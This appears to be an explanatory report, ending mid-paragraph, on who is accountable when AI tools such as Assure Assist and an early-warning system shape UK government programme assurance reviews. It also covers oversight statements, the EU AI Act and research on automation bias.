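# Who is accountable for AI-assisted decisions in public-sector programme assurance

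## Who does what in a government assurance review

In programme assurance, people from outside a programme judge whether it is likely to succeed. Governments use it for large undertakings such as railways, submarines and tax systems, which spend money for years before anyone can see a result. In the United Kingdom, it usually takes the form of an assurance review, in which a small team reads the programme's documents, interviews the people running it and gives advice, normally just before a major decision. The team has no power to stop the programme. Some reviewers now use AI tools to read the documents and flag risks, which raises the question of who is accountable for judgements those tools helped to shape. Because responsibility in British reviews is less clear than it appears even without AI, answering that question requires first establishing who is responsible for what in an ordinary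 review.

The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) arranges reviews of central government's largest and riskiest projects, which it lists in the Government Major Projects Portfolio. In its annual report, NISTA (2026) counted 189 projects on the list at the end of March 2026, with a combined whole-life cost of £924.2 billion. On 1 April the list shrank to about 80 under a reform that NISTA announced in *Government refocuses major projects to boost delivery of national priorities*. Departments' own teams now manage assurance for projects outside the portfolio, so they run many reviews that NISTA would once have arranged, and they can use the same guidance. Although the reviews are advisory, the Treasury often requires one before it will approve a project, as NISTA notes in the introduction to its review toolkit.

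### One gate review from start to finish

Reviews take place at fixed points in a programme's life, known as gates. Gate 0 is a strategic assessment, Gate 1 tests the business justification, Gate 2 the delivery strategy and Gate 3 the investment decision. For example, a department that has compared bids for a new case-management system and has a preferred supplier would have a Gate 3 review before signing the contract. In its workbook *Gate 3 Review*, NISTA asks reviewers to test whether the full business case holds together, whether the money is in place, and whether client and supplier can both carry out the plan. Reviewers examine how the department chose its supplier but do not revisit the choice itself. The workbook's questions are prompts, and NISTA warns teams against using them as a checklist. It also warns sponsors that a gate review does not replace an audit.

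NISTA sets out the procedure in three documents, all titled *Undertaking Project and Programme Assurance Reviews*: a briefing note for the review team, another for the sponsor and programme team, and a guide to preparing the report. The two briefing notes date from August 2026.

At the start of a programme, its manager draws up an Integrated Assurance and Approval Plan, a schedule of the checks and approvals the programme expects to face over roughly the next two years. NISTA's guide to these plans, *Integrated Assurance Strategies and Integrated Assurance and Approval Plans* (2026), sets out three levels of check: functional checks on matters such as security and finance, independent reviews (which include gate reviews), and audits. The sponsor, officially called the senior responsible owner (SRO), must make sure the programme follows the plan. The Treasury will not normally approve a major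 project that has not followed its plan.

Each review then needs a fresh Risk Potential Assessment, a form on which the sponsor or the programme team rates how risky the programme is. The rating generally decides whether NISTA arranges the review or delegates it to the department. Twelve to fourteen weeks before the review, a NISTA official called the assurance lead meets the programme manager to confirm this self-assessed rating, establish whether the programme is ready, set the scope and agree what skills the reviewers will need. NISTA's template agenda for this assessment meeting includes an item on what the SRO wants from the review (NISTA, 2026). The meeting is held this early because NISTA needs at least twelve weeks to find a team. Most reviewers are accredited civil servants, who cost the programme nothing. If no suitable civil servant is available, the assurance lead can bring in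 a contractor at the programme's expense.

The review team leader chairs a planning meeting of about three hours, roughly two weeks before the review. The team first talks to the assurance lead alone. The sponsor then joins to describe the programme's progress and risks and to name the concerns they want the team to address. Together they finalise the terms of reference. The reviewers and the programme team then settle the list of interviewees and documents. The review team also writes a code of conduct and discusses it with the sponsor.

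The reviewers then read the documents, with the leader deciding which ones everyone must see and which to give to a single member. From this reading and the workbook, the team picks its lines of enquiry, the questions and concerns it will pursue in interviews. A tool that summarises documents can sway those choices as easily as a colleague can. By this point, the programme team has already selected which documents to provide. NISTA tells programme teams not to withhold documents, but because reading time is short, it also encourages them to consider carefully what they provide, so an honest team could leave out an important one.

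The review consists of interviews and sometimes workshops. Interviewees speak on the understanding that nobody will attribute their views to them by name. Reviewers compare what they hear with what they have read and with their own experience, which NISTA calls triangulation. At the end of each day, they normally meet the sponsor to share emerging findings. The sponsor can correct errors, supply missing evidence and suggest other matters to explore, and nothing in the report should come as a surprise.

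On the final day, the team leader presents a draft report. It usually contains six to eight recommendations, which the team marks as critical, essential or recommended. It also lists "blockers", such as pending legislation, that the programme cannot remove by itself. The front of the report shows the Stage Gate Assessment, which is one of three colours. The sponsor may correct facts and grammar, but NISTA describes the colour as "non-negotiable".

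| Rating | What the team is judging | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Delivery on time, on cost and to the right quality looks highly likely, and no major open issue threatens it | Go on to the next stage |
| Amber | Delivery looks feasible. There are significant problems, but they seem soluble and need not cause an overrun if managers act promptly | Go on with time-limited conditions, and report back to NISTA and the Treasury on each |
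| Red | Delivery looks unachievable, because of major problems that do not seem manageable at this stage | Do not go on until the problems are down to an acceptable risk and someone has reconfirmed that the programme is viable |

Reviewers choose the colour rating by judgement. In the guide to preparing the report, NISTA gives them a set of indicators, including schedule, cost, benefits, governance, skills and dependencies, and describes red, amber and green for each, but reminds them that the overall assessment "is not a calculation". A team may score the indicators informally and need not record the scores. It rates the programme as it stood before anyone acted on the advice, and can award a green while telling the sponsor to fix something at once. The rating should clearly relate to the risks in the report. However, the team need not record how much weight it gave each indicator, so two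 competent teams might well choose different colours from the same evidence without either having made a traceable mistake.

NISTA's annual report uses the same colours, but different people often assign them. In March 2026 the portfolio had 29 green projects, 109 amber and 34 red, with 17 exempt. According to NISTA, sponsors supplied these ratings except where NISTA had supported or reviewed the project in the previous six months. A published amber rating may therefore be a sponsor's opinion of their own programme rather than a review team's judgement.

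The sponsor should have the final report within five working days of the end of the review. A copy always goes to NISTA or to the department's assurance coordinator, and another to the team that carries out the next review. A red rating also goes to the accounting officer, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, and leads to a follow-up review. Within five working days of delivering the report, the reviewers must dispose of the review documents. The department still has its own originals, but disposing of the reviewers' working set removes much of the evidence of how they got from the documents to the rating.

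### The formal roles

NISTA divides responsibility for a review between an assurance lead and a review team leader. The assurance lead arranges and manages the review, which includes holding the assessment meeting, briefing the team, attending the planning meeting and seeing that everyone follows the right process. The review team leader takes over at the planning meeting and is "accountable for the review", according to the briefing note for sponsors. When a department runs the review itself, its departmental assurance coordinator replaces the assurance lead, and the team leader's job stays the same. If a manager announces that "the assurance lead will be accountable for the AI tool's output", it is unclear which of the two people is meant, because in everyday speech "assurance lead" suggests the person in charge of a review. The title more likely refers to the official who arranges the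 review, who did not write the report.

| Role | Formal duty | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance lead | Arranges and manages the review | The sponsor, the department, NISTA and the Treasury |
| Review team leader | Leads the team, runs the review from the planning meeting onwards and delivers the report | Nobody in particular, on the wording of the notes |
| Team members | Gather and weigh evidence; help decide the rating and recommendations | The team leader, who gives feedback on their work |
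| Sponsor (SRO) | Briefs the team, provides access, owns the response to the recommendations | The accounting officer and, through that officer, Parliament |
| Accounting officer | Has the review done on their behalf; hears of any red rating | Parliament |

NISTA's notes do not identify anyone who can call on the team leader to explain how the team reached its view, even though they describe at length what the leader must do and whom they must talk to. For instance, if a high-risk programme is heading for a red rating, the leader must discuss it with the assurance lead and another NISTA adviser before the sponsor hears. The closest the notes come to this is a feedback form on the leader's performance, which the sponsor and each team member complete. NISTA keeps the forms on the leader's record, and they count towards quality assurance and accreditation. If the report is released under freedom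 of information law, NISTA blacks out the reviewers' names.

The rules on the sponsor's accountability are much firmer. Government Project Delivery, the civil service's project management function, makes the sponsor, or senior responsible owner (SRO), accountable for the programme's objectives, outcomes and benefits. It has long expected SROs of projects on the central portfolio to answer personally to Parliament. *Appointing senior responsible owners in government* (2026) extended that expectation from 1 April to SROs of departmental major projects, which need Treasury approval but are not on the central list, now a shorter one.

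The accounting officer, usually the department's top civil servant, must be able to assure Parliament that the department handles public money properly. They have little part in the sequence above. NISTA shares review outcomes with them for projects on the central portfolio, but they help agree what happens next only after a red rating.

### What it means to be accountable

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body such as a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This sense is narrower and more useful here than the common use of "accountable" as a compliment, much like "conscientious". Accountability in this sense requires all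 of these elements. A department that publishes its review reports is being transparent, but nobody has been held to account unless a particular forum examines them.

A sponsor fits the definition well. The appointment letter creates the obligation to give an account, and the forums are the accounting officer and Parliament's committees, which can ask what they like. A sponsor who gives a poor account risks at least public embarrassment and presumably the job. The review team leader fits the definition badly, because the leader's daily explanations during the review are about the state of the programme and are given to the sponsor, whose work the leader is judging. The leader's own conduct comes up only on the feedback form.

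British official usage distinguishes responsibility from accountability. In the definitions that Government Project Delivery uses, a responsible person has some control over an action, or is obliged to do it as part of a wider job, and several people can share that responsibility. An accountable person has to justify the action to someone with greater authority. Only one person can be accountable for a given matter, and the accountability "cannot be delegated or shared", although a senior person may hold a wider accountability that includes a junior person's. For example, a team member who reads the risk register and misses a warning in it was responsible for the reading, but the team leader is accountable for the report.

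Accountability is also distinct from legal liability. Courts are only one of the five kinds of forum Bovens lists, alongside political, administrative, professional and social ones. A reviewer who overlooks an obvious flaw in a business case may owe somebody an explanation without having broken any law. Nor does being accountable always mean being blamed. Forums often approve of what they hear and sometimes reward it, and Bovens deliberately wrote "consequences" where other scholars had written "sanctions" to avoid implying that the aim is always to find fault. He did insist that consequences be possible. That possibility, whether or not anyone acts on it, distinguishes giving an account from merely passing on information.

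Bovens also described the "problem of many hands", which applies fully to assurance reviews. Say our department signs its contract on a green rating and the system fails for a reason documented in its own files. The programme team may have left the relevant paper out of the bundle. A reviewer may have skimmed it. The review leader may have read it and thought it minor, or the assurance lead may have agreed to a team with nobody on it who could have understood it. A forum can hold the organisation accountable as a whole, the person at the top for everyone beneath, any member for the whole group, or each individual for what that individual did. Bovens thought the last of these was by far the most morally adequate, because it judges people by what they contributed. It is also the most demanding, because someone must establish who did what, and the reviewers' papers are gone within days of the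 report.

### Whose review is it?

NISTA describes the ownership of a review in several ways that are hard to reconcile. In both briefing notes, it describes reviews as independent, delivered on behalf of the accounting officer, and "jointly owned" by the department and NISTA. In the note for sponsors, it adds that it sees the SRO as "the primary client" and that reviewers work with stakeholders on the SRO's behalf. However, the planning template in its guide to assurance plans lists the primary client of a gate review as "NISTA/SRO".

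Some of this is a matter of tone, because NISTA wants sponsors to be candid and a sponsor will speak more freely to a partner than to an inspector. The phrases are also compatible if each refers to a different party. The review exists for the accounting officer and most directly helps the sponsor, NISTA and the department set it up together, and the reviewers alone decide the rating. I don't think this reading is strained, and the ban on negotiating the rating's colour supports it.

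The notes don't spell this out, though, and "jointly owned" is an awkward phrase in a system that makes one person accountable. It doesn't flatly contradict that rule, because ownership is not quite the same as accountability. But if the accounting officer in our example asks who should explain the mistaken green rating, the department can point to the reviewers' independence, the reviewers to the documents the department gave them, and NISTA to the team leader, and each can quote the guidance in support. If the review also uses software, all three can point to that as well.

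Australia separates the reviewers' advice from the SRO's decision more sharply. Its Department of Finance appoints independent teams to carry out very similar reviews, and its SROs (senior responsible officials in Australia) hold a similar post. The department's *Questions & Answers* for these officials describes the report as advice to the SRO. Responsibility for deciding what to do about it "remains entirely with the SRO and the sponsoring entity", the public body that runs the programme. A review does not alter that body's accountability. However, neither the SRO nor the entity may limit what the team examines, whom it interviews or which documents it sees, and they cannot change its recommendations. The team leader decides whether they are cooperating fully, and the team can suspend or cancel the review if they are not.

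A British sponsor has more say over the terms of reference at the start, but less discretion over the recommendations at the end. The SRO "will take ownership" of the recommendations and ensure that appropriate action follows. If the rating is amber, the programme must also report back to NISTA and the Treasury on the conditions attached. NISTA refers to "agreed" recommendations, which implies that a sponsor could decline one, but neither briefing note explains how to do so or where to record the reasons.

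The Australian rule has its own weakness, since it names two parties, "the SRO and the sponsoring entity", even though the same document elsewhere makes the SRO the single point of overall accountability. It also settles accountability only on the sponsor's side. Australian reviewers destroy their personal notes on the last day, leaving the final report as the only permanent record of the process, so asking them afterwards why they gave their advice is much harder than asking the sponsor why they followed or ignored it.

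## How AI tools enter an assurance review

Two AI tools can feed into British reviews. Assure Assist, formerly called Scout, reads a programme's documents before a review and lists possible problems for the team to investigate. The Early Warning System uses data that projects already send to NISTA to flag projects across the portfolio that are at risk of being rated red. Neither tool sets a rating, but both can influence what people notice before they choose one, so it matters where in the process each output arrives and who receives it.

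### From a document bundle to a ranked list

According to NISTA's *Supporting assurance reviews for government's infrastructure projects*, a review team can receive up to 150 documents and spend days analysing them. Assure Assist is meant to shorten that work. The government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), an in-house team of software developers, published the code for an early version that runs on a single laptop. The Cabinet Office's *IPA scout*, a copy of i.AI's repository, explains how to run it. (The IPA, or Infrastructure and Projects Authority, arranged reviews before NISTA did.) NISTA's own service runs on the Cabinet Office's cloud and has probably changed in its details, but public descriptions of it follow much the same sequence.

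Suppose a department has a preferred supplier for its case-management system and is approaching a Gate 3 review. Someone saves the programme's documents in a folder, such as the business case, risk register, board papers and draft contract. They add the review criteria, a set of plain tables based on the gate workbooks and related guidance. Before starting the run, they enter which gate the review is for and which language model will read the documents. Both settings have a large effect on the results. If they choose the wrong gate, the tool will test the papers against the wrong questions, and two models may well interpret the same paragraph differently.

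The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Scout (GOV.UK)* (2025) explains that once the run starts, the software cuts each document into segments, generates summaries and puts them in a vector database. This kind of database represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, so a search about a supplier's finances can find a paragraph on credit ratings that never uses the word "finances". The language model then evaluates the documents against the criteria, and the software saves the results in another database, which reviewers explore through a web page.

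The tool has two modules. Review compares the documents with the official guidance. Detect looks for patterns and connections between documents, which in our example might mean a go-live date in the business case that the supplier's plan contradicts. Reviewers first see the findings that the tool ranks as most relevant and certain, with links to the source pages. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, the tool processes a set of review documents in under five minutes.

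The links make some errors easy to catch. If the tool reports that the supplier's funding is unconfirmed and links to page 40 of the business case, a reviewer can check that page. A finding that something is missing is harder to check, because no single page proves an absence. The programme team may not have supplied the document, the search may have failed to retrieve the passage, or the gap may be real. If the tool overlooks a problem, the reviewer has no finding or link to check. A reviewer who stops after the first ten findings is also relying on the tool's ranking to judge that the rest matter less.

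The criteria deserve as much attention as the model. The Gate 3 workbook has more than forty core questions, plus extra sets for infrastructure, transformation, defence and digital projects. NISTA expects reviewers to adapt them to the programme, but a table of criteria stays the same until somebody edits it. Some questions are also much easier to answer from documents than others. Software can readily check whether the sponsor has an appointment letter, but the workbook also includes "healthy tension between sponsor and delivery team", which a reviewer has to meet people to assess. NISTA asks reviewers to pay as much attention to actual progress as to whether the paperwork exists, and a tool that reads only paperwork can help much less with judging progress.

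### From the incubator to the Treasury

In March 2024 the Infrastructure and Projects Authority (IPA) and three partner bodies set out a framework for using data analytics and AI in project delivery. Scout became the best-known product of the programme that followed. The team that built it, i.AI, began in the Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's Delivery Group as the *Incubator for Automation and Innovation*. In January 2025, according to the government's page *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, the team joined the Government Digital Service, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That month Government Project Delivery described Scout as a pilot "developed in-house", in beta testing and nearly ready to scale. In April the IPA, where Scout's main users worked, merged into NISTA, which is part of the Treasury.

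Official accounts differ on who created Scout. Government Project Delivery (2025) wrote that NISTA's team created and tested it with colleagues in No 10, i.AI and the Cabinet Office. NISTA's entry in a government catalogue of AI tools lists NISTA, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury as the organisations behind it. It is most likely that i.AI wrote much of the original code with the IPA, and that NISTA's Data and Insight team has looked after the tool since 2025. Grindlay (2026), that team's lead data scientist, listed Scout among its tools in *Hacking major projects* in April 2026.

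That identifies a team, but accountability requires a tool owner, a named person who decides what the tool is for, how people test it, when it changes and when to withdraw it. The public accounts of the tool name nobody in that position. This matters more now that Government Project Delivery has closed the data and AI programme that won money from the Government Efficiencies Accelerator Fund to develop and scale the tool. It describes the next phase as "business-as-usual adoption", which presumably means that Assure Assist is now part of someone's ordinary job.

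The evidence suggests that reviewers have tried Scout on real projects and that NISTA can now offer it more widely, but it does not show that the tool has become a routine part of reviews. The Government Analysis Function's *Case study* reports that reviews of 11 major projects had included a trial of Scout, equal to about one in seventeen of the 189 projects on the portfolio in March 2026. Government Project Delivery reports that beta testing was complete by June 2025, with 92.5 per cent accuracy in identifying lines of enquiry, and in 2026 called the tool stable and ready to support reviews of portfolio projects. NISTA's catalogue entry, as archived in July 2026, still had it in a "testing phase", but the entry also uses the old name and may be out of date.

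### Flags that arrive between reviews

NISTA's annual report of July 2026 describes the Early Warning System as a new tool already entering review processes, but does not name Assure Assist. Projects on the portfolio send NISTA a data return every quarter, and sponsors supply an updated rating of their own project. The Early Warning System uses existing portfolio data to flag projects that may move to red. Grindlay calls it a machine-learning system. Such a system finds patterns in the records of past projects and looks for them in current ones. NISTA has said little in public about which data count most or how far ahead the system forecasts.

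The system forecasts a rating, which is a person's opinion of the project, often the sponsor's. A sponsor who plays down trouble can therefore distort both the input data and the rating the system is meant to predict. NISTA has found the system particularly helpful for projects that NISTA is not actively monitoring. Those are sensible targets, but the April 2026 reform has presumably moved many of them from the central portfolio to departments, and the system can keep monitoring them only if it still receives their data.

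A document tool used during a review is part of a process that already has assigned people and dates. The sponsor, for example, can object to a mistaken finding before it reaches the report. When a forecast from quarterly data flags a project four months after its last review, no such process is in place. Someone has to decide whether to make a phone call, bring in expert help, hold a review earlier or do nothing. NISTA's guide to assurance plans provides for further assurance or intervention when planned assurance finds a major project in significant difficulty. Such a forecast is not planned assurance, and the guide does not mention AI. The published guidance does not require anyone to record a decision to ignore a flag or to leave an unflagged project alone.

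The two outputs also need different kinds of checking. A forecast cannot be checked against a page in a source document, but the person who receives it can look at the returns behind it, question the project team or wait for the next quarter. If NISTA steps in and the project recovers, it will be hard to tell whether the warning was right or a false alarm. Stepping in can also mean that NISTA, rather than the sponsor, rates the project in the annual report.

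A flag can influence the project's next review. The assurance lead briefs the team leader beforehand on wider issues affecting the programme, and a forecast of red would be an obvious issue to mention. NISTA tells reviewers not to have "preconceived ideas about the outcomes of the review", but a team that has heard the forecast may well arrive with some. Withholding it would also be a problem, because the team is there to find risks and the flag may be right. Telling the reviewers after they have drafted their own lines of enquiry would preserve some independence but leave less time to follow up the flag.

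### AI-drafted papers and tools elsewhere

AI may have shaped the documents before any reviewer opens them. The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator* describes a British web application similar in design to Assure Assist. A language model analyses a user's documents using guidance that the authority's experts have selected. It then produces a first draft of a fraud risk assessment, which could later be included in a review bundle.

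Grindlay's team won a government hackathon in April 2026 with Cub, a prototype it built in a day. Cub turns a project's initiation document and early scoping papers into a plan with costs and a risk register. If departments adopt something like it, a reviewer could use Assure Assist to check a risk register that another AI tool wrote. Cub draws on the Teal Book, the government's project delivery guidance, so its registers might meet official criteria even if the programme team hadn't thought hard about the risks.

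Public descriptions of AI tools for project assurance are scarce outside Britain. Infrastructure Australia, the federal government's adviser on infrastructure, says it uses AI for workplace productivity and "analytics for insights". Its *Transparency Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* rules out AI for decision-making and promises that its people will assess all AI outputs. The statement is a general disclosure and does not describe a counterpart to Assure Assist. It identifies the Chief Digital & Data Officer as the accountable official for AI, who reports regularly to the body's accountable authority and its audit committee. The British accounts of Assure Assist identify nobody comparable.

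### What the guidance tells reviewers and sponsors

NISTA published its updated review toolkit in August 2026, more than a year after Scout finished beta testing and a month after the annual report announced the Early Warning System. NISTA's briefing notes for review teams and for sponsors do not mention AI. The Gate 3 workbook mentions it only as something an infrastructure project might adopt, and calls it "Artificial Technology (AI)". NISTA's guidelines for new reviewers (2026) have sections on skills, accreditation and training, but none on AI. NISTA's *Assurance Review assessment meeting agenda template* (2026) lists flip charts and site access under review administration, but not software. At the top of NISTA's *Guide to Preparing an Assurance Review Report*, an automatic description of a picture ends with the warning "AI-generated content may be incorrect".

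NISTA may well give separate instructions to the teams that use Assure Assist, but a sponsor who relies on the briefing note would not learn that software might read the programme's papers. The note was plainly written with human reviewers in mind, and says they will treat the papers "in complete confidence" and use them only for the review.

The early version of Scout keeps its project data and results in what the Cabinet Office calls a persistent data store. The toolkit does not make clear whether the five-day rule for disposing of review papers covers that store. If it does, the record of the tool's output to reviewers would be deleted with their papers. If it does not, material from confidential documents could be kept past the date given to the sponsor. Keeping a record of the findings without the documents might be a reasonable compromise, but NISTA would need to tell sponsors about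 it.

### The decisions these outputs can influence

Government Project Delivery reported in 2025 that Scout helps review teams halve their preparation time. Presumably some of that saving comes from reading less, so the tool's influence begins with the choice of what to read. The list below follows the decisions roughly in the order they arise and shows where an output could change someone's mind. How often this has happened is unknown.

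| Decision | Who makes it | What could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a project needs help or an earlier review | NISTA | An early-warning flag, or the lack of one |
| How risky the programme is, which generally decides who arranges the review | The sponsor or programme team proposes a rating; the assurance lead confirms it | An early-warning flag |
| What the review should cover and which skills the team needs | The assurance lead and programme manager at first; the review team and sponsor finalise the terms of reference | A flag, or Assure Assist's findings from papers supplied early |
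| Which documents everyone reads and which go to one person | The team leader, after discussion with the team | Assure Assist's summaries and page links |
| Which lines of enquiry to pursue | The review team | The ranked findings, including what sits too low for anyone to reach |
| Whom to interview, what to ask and which further papers to request | The review team; the programme team helps to settle the interview list | Findings of missing or contradictory evidence |
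| Whether a concern holds up against the interviews | The review team | The cited pages, and the first impression that the finding made |
| Which concerns become recommendations, and how urgent they are | The review team | Findings that the team has taken up, and perhaps their original ranking |
| Whether the Stage Gate Assessment is red, amber or green | The review team, with the leader presenting it | The evidence that earlier findings led the team to collect, and any expectation that a flag created |
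| What to do about the report, and how to rate the project in the next quarterly return | The sponsor | Recommendations that began as an AI finding, and any flag that NISTA shares |

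## What statements of human oversight settle and what they leave open

Every decision in that table belongs to a person or a team, and official descriptions of AI tools tend to stress this. In its catalogue entry for Scout, as Assure Assist was then called, NISTA says the tool is there "to support rather than replace NISTA assessor expertise". This is a human-oversight statement, a general assurance that people remain in control of, or responsible for, what an AI tool produces. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* include a blunter one: "People, not AI systems, remain responsible for decisions."

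Statements of human oversight rule out the excuse that the computer decided. Software cannot justify itself to a parliamentary committee or face consequences for a bad answer, so it cannot be accountable in Bovens's sense. Such statements can also stop a public body from passing responsibility to whoever built the tool. The *AI Playbook* (UK Government, 2025), the main guidance on AI for British departments, makes the public organisation "always" responsible for any output or decision that AI supports.

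That still leaves many candidates, from the assurance lead to whoever maintains the software. To find out what a statement commits any of them to, it helps to ask who oversees the tool, which outputs they oversee, what they have to do, and how anyone could later tell that they had done it.

### Four questions for each statement

NISTA's description of Scout leaves almost all of this open. It mentions assessors without specifying which ones. It doesn't distinguish the summaries from the findings or the ranking, and "support" describes the tool's role rather than anything an assessor must do. The description would fit a team that opened every link and rejected half the findings, but also one that copied the top ten straight into its interview plan.

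The Playbook goes further in its fourth principle, which calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages" and requires people to validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. Teams should also design and document the stages at which meaningful human review takes place, decide what other information the reviewer will consider, and keep records that let someone trace what happened. A team that did all this would have answered the four questions, but the Playbook cannot answer them for it. The Playbook is best read as an instruction to write down a specific arrangement, and a department that quotes the fourth principle as its oversight arrangement has not done so.

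The Playbook gives three answers to the question of who is responsible. The organisation is responsible for everything. A senior responsible owner (SRO) should be accountable for the use of AI in a particular project. The end-user should "assume responsibility for the outputs and decisions" of the systems they use. These answers are compatible if several people can be responsible and only one accountable, as Government Project Delivery's definitions allow. But the title "SRO" is ambiguous in a review that uses Assure Assist, because there are two possible SROs, one for the AI tool and one for the programme under review. Anyone in the review who reads that "the SRO is accountable for the use of AI" will probably think of the programme's SRO, who did not choose the tool and cannot switch it off.

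European law is more detailed. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal effects of writing this psychological idea into a statute in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They are concerned, among other things, that the Act unevenly divides the job of countering the bias between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that use it.

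Almost everything on that list is an ability, which a person can have without using. The fifth paragraph of Article 14, however, requires a specific action. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two people with the right competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control, but the rule shows that a law written for many different systems can still specify what people must do.

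| Statement | Who oversees? | Which output? | By what act? | How would anyone know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISTA on Scout | "Assessors" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| UK Government's Playbook | The organisation, an SRO and the end-user | Mainly high-risk decisions; the team chooses the stages | Validation or intervention, which the team must define | From the team's own documents and records |
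| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Whoever has the oversight job | Any output of a high-risk system | None in particular; the person must be able to interpret, override or stop | The paragraph sets no test of whether the person did so |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two competent people | One biometric match | Each separately verifies and confirms it | An inspector could ask for both confirmations |

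### Which legal duties reach a programme review

The EU's rule on human oversight, Article 14, would not govern a British review, and probably not a French or German one. It applies only to high-risk systems and aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Software that reads business cases is not obviously high-risk. The duties are also not yet in force. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the other.

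British data protection law has a similar gap. When the Playbook came out in February 2025, Article 22 of the UK GDPR barred organisations from using automated processing alone to make certain decisions with legal or similarly significant consequences for individuals. Parliament has since revised the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but the rule still concerns decisions about individuals. An assurance review falls outside it both because the review judges a programme and because people choose the rating. A red rating may well damage a sponsor's career, but it is still not an automated decision about the sponsor.

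Some duties do apply. A review bundle will name staff and may comment on how well they do their jobs, so it contains personal data even though the review is about a programme. According to the Playbook, the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, requires an impact assessment when an organisation processes personal data with innovative technology. Central departments must also publish information about algorithmic tools they use in decision-making, using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. On a plain reading, that includes a tool whose findings feed into a rating. But the public record describes the tool in general and would not show who checked a particular finding before the department signed the contract for its case-management system.

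Public law, which requires public bodies to act rationally and fairly, is a more distant possibility. The Playbook warns that a department may face a legal challenge over a procurement if it cannot show that an automated assessment was fair and unbiased. A losing bidder for the case-management contract might bring such a challenge, but it would concern the department's choice of supplier, which gate reviewers do not revisit. A court would therefore probably have little reason to ask what Assure Assist had flagged.

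Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) tested two tools against the Playbook, including its principle on meaningful human control, and criticised the safeguards against inaccurate information entering decisions. The same concern applies to Assure Assist, but a person refused asylum can bring a claim before a court or tribunal, whereas a programme under assurance review has no rights. Taxpayers who lose money when a bad contract goes ahead are unlikely to find out that a tool missed the warning.

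That leaves most of the questioning to people inside government or close to it. In May 2026 the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, published its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* for the committees that scrutinise how public bodies manage risk. The guide suggests that they ask whether there is "clear accountability for safe, ethical and effective AI use". Telling a committee that Assure Assist supports rather than replaces assessors would not answer that question.

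### Whether people catch the errors

Academic criticism of these statements predates the current tools. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green thought the restrictions on solely automated decisions were the weakest, because even token human involvement is enough to avoid them. An assurance review would not count as solely automated, however little the reviewers read.

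Giving people discretion over whether to follow algorithms did not work much better. Green collected studies in which people, including experts, followed bad advice from algorithms and overrode good advice. None of the policies that called for meaningful human involvement defined it precisely, and research cast doubt on the features usually thought to make it meaningful. For example, explanations could make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

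Green also identified a contradiction in a Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis*. The state's Supreme Court let judges consult a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, and it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because he would have received the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that never does is pointless. Similarly, nobody can promise that Assure Assist will both save reviewers reading time and leave their judgement untouched.

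Much of Green's evidence came from risk scores and facial recognition, where an official sees a number or a match and may have little to check it against. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a study in a similar setting, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The product was fictitious and its error rate artificial, so these figures cannot be applied to ordinary practice, but they show that expertise only partly protects against wrong suggestions.

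A finding with a link to page 40 of the business case ought to be easier to check than a bare score, and the most encouraging recent experiment suggests that it is. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the Los Angeles court that handles uncontested debt claims. They built a tool much like Assure Assist. It stores each case's filings in a vector database, searches them for evidence on seven legal requirements, and gives a verdict on each requirement with quotations from the filings. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the tool, and collected 204 case reviews from each group.

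Students with the tool judged the average requirement correctly 5.3 percentage points more often than unaided students, and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some wrong verdicts on points that unaided students got right. The tool's correct answers more than made up for these errors. On six of the seven requirements, students with the tool scored slightly higher than the tool did alone, although that difference could be due to chance.

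So human oversight can work, at least under these conditions, but they were favourable. The students had ten minutes per case, while court staff average about four. Their questions, such as whether a debt was too old to sue over, had definite answers, whereas a Gate 3 team has to judge whether a business case is credible. Probably most important, the students had to mark every requirement as satisfied or not satisfied, even where the tool had found nothing wrong. A reviewer working down a ranked list of findings is not prompted to consider problems missing from the list.

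How much of its own assessment a tool displays also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran ten parallel experiments, each with about 72 online workers, who judged whether sentences written by a language model were accurate. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60 per cent of the time.

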